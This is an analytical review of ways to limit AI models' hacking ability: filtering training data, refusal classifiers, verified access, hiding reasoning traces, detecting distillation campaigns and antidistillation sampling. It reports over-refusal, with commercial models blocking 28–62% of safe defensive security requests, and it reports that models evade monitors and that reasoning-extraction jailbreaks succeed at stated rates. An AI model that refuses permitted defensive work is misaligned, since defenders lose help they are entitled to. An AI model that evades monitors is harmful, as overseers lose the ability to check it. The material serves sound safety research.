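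Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, are more pessimistic. They argue that cyber risk comes mainly from general reasoning and the ability to write code, which remain after a developer deletes every example of an exploit. They add that a filter has to be comprehensive, while an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally. Theirs is a position paper without an experiment of its own. The argument is convincing for simple flaws in small, neglected programs, where a good programmer could work out an attack from scratch. It's less convincing for modern browsers and operating systems, where attacks depend more on established methods.

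Hacking skills would probably be easier to restore to a model than biology skills. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that a shortage of good training material would hold attackers back, but *Feyospace-v1* built almost 70,000 practice tasks from public vulnerability records. A computer can check the model's attempts, so the attacker doesn't need experts to write or mark the answers. A filter might still delay someone with little money or expertise, but it would be a much weaker obstacle to a group that already knows how to run reinforcement learning.

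An agent can also look up material that was filtered out of its training data. In the *Deep Ignorance* test, the supplied passage contained the answer, and the paper points out that a person with a search tool could have found such a passage without the model. Hacking is different because the agent also acts on what it reads. A security manual doesn't give a model practice, so a filtered agent would presumably do worse than an unfiltered one with the same manual, but better than its own score without the manual suggests.

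Of these projects, only *Mark, Don't Erase* includes a cyber experiment, and its method leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. After training the model on text with the hazardous passages marked, the researchers taught it to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse when it was absent. A company that runs the model on its own computers can make sure the public only uses it without the marker.

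In the biology version, with Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while average accuracy on three more ordinary subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Plain refusal training lowered that average to 47.9%. When the researchers supplied the marker, the model again answered about 80% of the hazardous questions correctly, so the training had changed when the model uses its hazardous knowledge but removed almost none of it. The researchers do not claim that the method would protect a model whose weights are public.

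For the cyber version, they again used Qwen2.5-14B and marked about 35% of the sentences in 849 security documents. At any given accuracy on hazardous questions within the tested range, the marked model scored higher in computer security and college-level computer science than models treated with unlearning or refusal training. The paper shows this in a graph and gives no exact figures for the loss in computer science. The hazardous questions were multiple-choice, so the experiment measured the model's answers about hacking and did not test whether it could hack.

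The filtering studies didn't test hacking either. *Deep Ignorance* and the Anthropic study used multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, and the experiments on medicine used text prediction and medical questions. Training a model from scratch is expensive, and the models researchers can afford are mostly too weak to carry out an attack even without a filter. The studies provide good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but almost no direct evidence about whether it can keep a model from breaking into a computer.

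### Insecure code and weaker defence

Filtering security material out of a model's training data might lead it to write programs full of security flaws. Many people now use code from models without a security expert's review, and a serious flaw in an internet-facing program can let an attacker take over the machine. The filter could therefore make the model less capable of attacks but leave more flaws for other attackers to exploit.

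How much a filter harms a model's ability to write safe programs depends on what it removes. To write safe programs, a model needs to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them. It doesn't need to know how to turn a memory error into control of a machine, or how to get past the protections that compilers and operating systems add automatically. It also doesn't need the details of last year's vulnerabilities, which mainly help people attack machines that lack the latest updates. A filter could in principle remove this material and leave the lessons about safe programming. Reading unsafe code might also teach a model to imitate the mistakes rather than avoid them.

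The separation is harder for a commit that adds a missing length check, because the model learns from it both how to program safely and where the flaw was. Masking only the new line would be counterproductive, since the model would still train on the faulty code around it but never practise writing the check. It would be more sensible to drop the history of changes and keep only the finished programs, which contain the check without showing that it was ever missing. This solution would be incomplete, because old, faulty copies remain all over the web. A developer could test the effect by giving the same programming tasks to models trained with and without the filtering and counting the flaws in their answers.

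Security teams attack their own systems to learn how an intruder would get in, and a model that can find flaws but not exploit them is less help in deciding which flaws to fix first. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that developers should build strong offensive agents, confine them to audited cyber ranges, and distil their findings into agents that only defend. That last step may be difficult, because in OpenAI's experiment with reasoning traces, records of programming and defensive work were enough to give one student model an advantage over another on tests of exploitation.

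Defenders need this skill, but not every public model has to have it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and train a copy on the missing material for vetted users, rather than training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a restricted library, since filtered models can still use information they are given. For hacking, the retrained model would probably be more useful than the library, because exploitation depends so much on practice.

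Filtering also limits only the models whose developers choose it. If one company filters its open-weight model and another publishes an equally good unfiltered one, attackers will use the second, while customers of the first may get less secure code. The case for filtering is stronger when the unfiltered model would clearly be more capable of attacks than any other open-weight model.

### How synthetic data could undo a filter

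Filtering web text does not cover the synthetic data that developers also use for training. The teacher model that generates this data was usually trained on the material the filter was meant to remove. The same filter can catch an open explanation of an attack, but it would be much less likely to catch a record of the teacher debugging an ordinary program. Such a record may never mention security but can still give the student model practice at a step used in attacks.

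Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiments show that harmless-looking answers can raise a student model's dangerous skills. Their main student had presumably already read a lot of chemistry. The answers may have helped it use that knowledge, in which case a properly filtered student would gain less, or they may have taught it new chemistry, in which case a filtered student could gain just as much.

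In one *Deep Ignorance* experiment, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite hazardous biology documents to make them wrong. They expected training on these documents to make their filtered models even more ignorant, but it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

The researchers suspect that this apparent leak past the filter arose because the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test. The rewritten documents may also have kept some true statements from the originals, which would be a real leak, though an obvious one. In this experiment Claude was rewriting hazardous text, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a teacher wrote about a harmless subject.

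To measure how much hacking skill leaks through synthetic programming data, researchers could train two copies of a filtered model on equal amounts of it. One copy would train on data from an unfiltered teacher and the other on data from a filtered teacher with similar programming ability, after both sets had passed through the same security filter. If the first copy became better at hacking than the second, the difference would be skill that the security filter had failed to stop. Closely matched teachers would be hard to find, because filtering strong enough to reduce the second teacher's hacking skill might also make it worse at programming.

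A developer could try to avoid the leak by using only teachers that lack the unwanted skill. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who made a model unlearn a subject, then trained a student model from scratch on its outputs. The student could match a model trained only on harmless data. The students had at most 500 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large models. The approach would also rule out the strongest commercial models as teachers, since they are good at hacking.

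## Safeguards on what a model puts out

A company that keeps a model's weights private can control what each customer receives instead of removing the model's hacking skill. These output safeguards aim both to stop users from getting the model's help with an attack and to stop other models from learning to attack by training on its answers. A safeguard can achieve the first aim and do almost nothing for the second.

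### Why checking each request is not enough

A perfect classifier would read every request to a model and block exactly those that would help somebody break into a computer, such as a request for an attack on a company's payroll server. If a customer sent in 100,000 ordinary bugs, the classifier would correctly let the model return the repairs and the commands it ran to find each fault, because nobody can break into anything with a repaired program. But the customer could then train a student model on those responses, and it may learn ways of investigating software that are also useful in an attack.

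The risk from distillation comes from many requests taken together. The Center for a New American Security points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often, and a classifier that checks one request at a time can't detect either choice. A stricter classifier wouldn't help much, because it would have to block ordinary programming requests, which are a large part of the provider's business.

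It is still uncertain how much hacking skill a student model would gain from harmless answers, although student models in the chemistry study did gain dangerous skill from them.

### Refusals, classifiers and verified access

Providers mainly use three safeguards against direct misuse. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate classifiers that can block a request or an answer, and restrict some abilities to customers whose identity they have checked. Providers can update the classifiers without retraining the model.

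OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes how the company combines them. It trains its models to refuse requests that would enable "clear cyber abuse" while remaining as helpful as possible for defence and education. When its monitoring detects something suspicious, OpenAI may block the output, send the request to a less capable model, or refer the account for enforcement, which involves automated and human review. The company concedes that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without severely affecting defenders.

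Developers also have to rework refusals for each new model. OpenAI reports that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests after finding that both models were worse than earlier ones at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The report comes from the models' system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

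### What the safeguards cost defenders

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to use leading commercial models to respond. The commercial models refused to help with critical defensive work, and Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to measure refusals of safe and risky requests together.

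Their benchmark contains 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities and capture-the-flag puzzles. Each task has three phases, which the model attempts separately. In security analysis, the model has to find and explain a vulnerability without a description of it. In the other two, it receives the description and has to write a proof of concept or an exploit.

Saebo and colleagues count all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. Proofs of concept vary, so three security experts rated each on a four-point scale by how much work an attacker would still have to do. A proof of concept at level 1 only shows that the flaw exists, while one at level 4 already achieves the attacker's goal or needs only a trivial change to do so. For their main results, they treat levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

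To check the scale, the researchers asked two open-weight models to develop exploits with and without a working proof of concept. On tasks involving level 4 flaws, DeepSeek's model succeeded on 26 of 27 with the proof of concept and 15 without it. At level 3 the gain was smaller, from 14 to 17 of 24. Xiaomi's model also improved at both levels. Some proofs of concept therefore give an attacker real help, and a safeguard that let all of them through would be too lenient.

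Ten models took the benchmark, and most of the commercial ones did not distinguish between proofs of concept at all:

| Model | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused | Risky tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
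| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3–63.6% |

The last column covers only the tasks whose results the researchers could check automatically. The five strictest models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Opus 4.8 refused lower-risk proofs of concept more often than higher-risk ones, the opposite of what a defender would want.

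The providers' content filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the commercial models' 5,614 refusals, so the benchmark mostly measured classifiers and gives little evidence of what the models would have declined by themselves. GPT-6 Astra's filter stopped almost every blocked request immediately, while Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before its filter intervened. In 12 cases involving Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the refusal came after the model had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit.

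The conclusion that the strictest models are too cautious depends partly on where the researchers set the threshold between safe and risky requests. When two experts rated the same request, they gave exactly the same rating only about half the time, and about one time in six they disagreed about whether it was safe or risky. A provider might reasonably decide to refuse every proof of concept. GPT-6 Astra met that standard almost perfectly, accepting 425 of the 430 analysis requests and refusing everything else.

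The open-weight models also completed 62–68% of the safe tasks, the highest rates in the benchmark by the main threshold. An attacker who is refused by one model can therefore use another for this kind of work, and so can a defender able to run one. But the tasks involve known flaws, and open-weight models have done much worse at difficult exploits such as those for Chrome's JavaScript engine. Strict safeguards probably matter most for attacks that only the best closed models can carry out.

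### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe forbidden use by its purpose. OpenAI refers to "clear cyber abuse", and Anthropic writes about preventing state and non-state actors from using AI for malicious cyber activities. A request for a proof of concept rarely reveals its purpose, because a defender checking a fix and an attacker preparing a break-in may ask for the same thing. In practice, the companies' classifiers have to sort requests by the type of work involved.

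*CyberDualEval* gives some idea of which requests models refuse. GPT-6 Astra agreed to almost all requests to explain a flaw and refused almost all requests to demonstrate one. Opus 5.5 was stricter and accepted only 37.6% of the safe requests. It refused every proof of concept, so it must have accepted about half of the analysis requests, which involve no attack.

That figure probably overstates how much help Anthropic withholds. When the classifier blocks a request to Opus 5.5, Anthropic can pass it to Claude Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues stopped the run at that point and recorded a refusal, but a real customer might still have received a useful analysis from Opus 5. All but five of Opus 5.5's refusals were switches of this kind. Since Opus 5 is much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, the switch may hinder defenders only slightly and attackers more.

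Customers can't reliably get safe requests accepted by explaining who they are. On a 50-task subset, the researchers added realistic context to the requests, for instance that the user worked in security engineering. Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of safe requests without the context and between 37.0% and 50.7% with it, depending on the wording. Added context also made GPT-5.6 Terra refuse fewer risky requests, so unverified claims can help dishonest users.

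Verified access is meant to solve this problem by checking the customer instead of trusting the prompt. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would offer vetted defenders tiered access to stronger capabilities, though it was still working out which capabilities to restrict. Its later cyber models have followed this approach. Verification establishes who opened an account but not what that person will do with the answers. Vetted customers also receive answers about attacks that ordinary customers can't get, and these would be better training data for distilling a hacking model. Providers therefore have reason to watch for distillation among verified accounts too.

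### Hiding the model's reasoning

Providers can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models, most commonly by hiding the reasoning trace. OpenAI's experiment suggests that hiding the trace withholds useful training information, at least from a student model with a large token budget.

Hiding text works only if customers can't get it some other way. Outside researchers got past earlier protections at more than one provider, but Tom's Hardware reports that they could not repeat their attacks after the providers fixed the flaws.

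OpenAI has since published results from an internal test of its newer protections, in which automated attackers tried to recover the model's reasoning. They recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKdiario, which adds that OpenAI used six attacker models and let the attacks adapt to the system's responses.

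These are large improvements, but the test is OpenAI's own. It also compares two different models with two different sets of safeguards, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. An average over attacks may hide one that works much more often than the rest, and human attackers may think of methods that the automated attacks didn't include.

Even at a low success rate, a large-scale distiller can collect useful traces. If every attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, collecting 1,000 traces would take about 111,000 attempts, compared with fewer than 4,400 at the old rate of 22.9%. Since a thousand good examples can be enough to improve a student model, 111,000 attempts might be worthwhile if nobody noticed them. The new protections are therefore much more valuable if the provider can also detect a customer, or a group of customers, making that many attempts.

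### Finding coordinated accounts

A distiller can spread its requests over many accounts. If 15,000 accounts each ask 20 programming questions, they collect 300,000 answers a day. Each account still looks like one moderately busy programmer, so a provider has to look for connections between accounts to detect the distillation.

OpenAI searches for signals in requests and accounts and, once it confirms a violation, acts against the whole network. The July campaign that it partly attributed to people linked to Moonshot involved related activity from more than 15,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports OpenAI's statement that it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July, four weeks after the first activity. The company banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and tightened its controls on new sign-ups. Asianet Newsable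 reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares warning signs with other providers.

Anthropic says it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, and that early evidence suggests its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by about 90–99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic can measure only the collection it detects. Applied to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, a reduction of that size would still leave about 1.5 to 15 million.

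Better protection at one company may also send distillers to another. IBTimes UK relays claims from anonymous sources that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI's models. No published records confirm this, but it is plausible because a distiller needs only one good teacher model. This risk gives competing providers a reason to share information about suspicious accounts.

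Detecting distillation also carries a risk of error. A university course could produce hundreds of new accounts that use the same network and ask nearly identical programming questions. The provider would have to distinguish these students from a distiller, even though every answer is harmless in both cases.

### Why code is hard to protect

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested whether changing a teacher's answers would make them less useful to a student. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were about programming, and Jiang applied nine versions of four basic defences to the answers before training the student on them. The main measure is distillation effectiveness:

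distillation effectiveness = score of student trained on protected answers / score of student trained on unprotected answers

A value of 1 means that the defence made no difference to the student's final score, and a value near 0 means that the student was left with almost no ability on the test. The table shows the strongest version of each defence:

| Defence | Student's maths score | Student's code score | Effectiveness for code | Average loss in quality for users |
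|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 1.000 | – |
| Rewording answers | 69.4% | 90.2% | 0.986 | 7.0% |
| Replacing 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 1.026 | 9.8% |
| Removing the reasoning steps | 31.4% | 93.9% | 1.026 | 31.1% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 1.020 | 4.6% |

Code generation remained effective in all nine versions, never scoring below 0.973. The lowest and highest scores differ by only eight of the test's 164 problems, so the apparent improvements are probably due to chance.

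Jiang suggests that code is hard to protect because a program contains the logic of its solution. A student model can learn almost nothing about method from a mathematical answer of "42", but it can learn how to solve a problem from a working program, even without an explanation. If this is right, hiding a model's reasoning does little to stop a student from learning from the finished code. It would protect offensive skill mainly where that skill depends on steps the code leaves out, such as deciding where to look for a flaw and what to try after a failure.

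The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the scores suggest, because distillation effectiveness doesn't account for what the student could do before training. Suppose the student already solved 88% of the code problems, and training on unprotected answers raised that to 91.5%. A defence that lowered the final score to 89.0% would have removed 2.5 of the 3.5 points gained, or 71%, but effectiveness would still be 0.973. Jiang deliberately chose a capable student, so the high values may partly reflect skill it already had.

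Some of the defences also barely changed the code. When Jiang replaced 30% of the answers with ones meant to be wrong, the teacher's own code score fell by only about 1%, because many of the replacement programs still passed the tests. Removing reasoning from code meant removing explanatory comments, which left the programs intact.

The maths result has a different problem, which is that removing the steps may often have damaged or lost the answer as well. The teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, although deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change its answer. If so, the student did badly partly because its training data was poor. Users would not see this drop in accuracy if a provider let its model reason in private and then showed them the final answer.

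The study covers one pair of related models and a distiller who makes no attempt to clean the data, and it tested short Python functions but no hacking tasks. It still shows that simple changes to answers are unlikely to stop a student model from learning to program well. To the extent that hacking skill comes with programming skill, such changes are also unlikely to stop the student from learning to hack.

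### Outputs designed to spoil training

A more sophisticated defence chooses the teacher's words so that they remain useful to a reader but harm a student model trained on them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) do this one token at a time in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will use, so it substitutes a small model of its own, called the proxy.

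For each possible next token y, the method estimates how much training on that token would harm the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its error on a task that the provider wants to protect. A small training step of size η on token y changes the error by

Δ(y) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p_θ(y)) − ℓ(θ) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p_θ(y)⟩

Here p_θ(y) is the probability the proxy assigns to y after the text so far, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A positive Δ means training on the token would make the proxy worse at the task.

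Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But the inner product is also the rate at which log p_θ(y) changes when the parameters move in the direction g = ∇ℓ(θ), which makes the proxy worse. The provider can therefore prepare two slightly altered copies of the proxy, one a little worse at the task and one a little better, and compare the probabilities they give to each token:

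Δ̂(y) = [log p_{θ+εg}(y) − log p_{θ−εg}(y)] / 2ε

where ε is a small number. One pass through each copy gives the estimate for the whole vocabulary. The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(y)/τ + λΔ̂(y))

The first term is the teacher's ordinary preference, where p_T is its probability for the token and τ controls randomness. The second term favours tokens that would harm a student, and λ controls how strongly. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), the teacher's answers get worse as λ rises, but the student gets worse faster.

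In one example, the teacher scored 72% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and ordinary distillation produced a student that scored up to 52%. When Savani and colleagues made the teacher's choices more random, the teacher lost about 4% and the student still scored about 52%. Antidistillation sampling reduced the student's score to as low as 40% for the same loss to the teacher. It also worked when the student came from a different model family than the proxy.

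The experiments covered mathematics and general knowledge, with reasoning traces as the training data. Commercial providers mostly hide those traces, so they would have to alter answers and code to protect what customers can still see. That is harder, because one badly chosen token can stop a program from working or give it a security flaw. If hacking and programming skills depend on the same examples, it might also be impossible to weaken a student model's hacking without weakening its programming.

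Distillers can also adapt. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, 2026) tested leading defences against students that give more weight to the most valuable examples. On two mathematics benchmarks, these students recovered substantially more of the teacher's skill than expected from tests with passive students. Much of the apparent advantage of defences that need heavy computation over one that needs little disappeared. Allouah concludes that strong distillation remains hard to stop.

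*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying on assumptions about the student and for being easy to detect. A distiller who notices odd answers can clean them or choose another teacher, but cleaning doesn't always work. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), the defence altered the style of the teacher's reasoning, and paraphrasing the text with a program did not restore the student's performance on school-level mathematics. That is encouraging for defenders, but a paraphrasing program is a fairly weak test compared with a company that can afford to try many ways of processing its data.

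### The cost to customers of hidden reasoning

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. When an agent works alone for hours, its reasoning is often the first sign that it has gone wrong. A customer who can read it may stop the agent before it deletes something, rather than find out afterwards. O'Shei accepts that reasoning traces are not always reliable but thinks they shouldn't become trade secrets by default.

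Part of OpenAI's answer is that customers still get explanations. It trains its models to protect their exact reasoning but still explain their work when a customer has a legitimate reason to ask, and it provides summaries. The company also monitors the hidden reasoning. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls preserving this ability a core research goal.

This is a reasonable answer for dangers that OpenAI looks for, but a customer may care about mistakes that OpenAI has no reason to notice, such as an agent misunderstanding which of two databases is the backup, and a summary might leave that detail out. OpenAI's monitoring may also be getting less dependable. The company found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to try. The system card quoted by thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this than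 GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Customers can still inspect the commands an agent runs on their own computers, but the agent may have deleted the wrong database by then.
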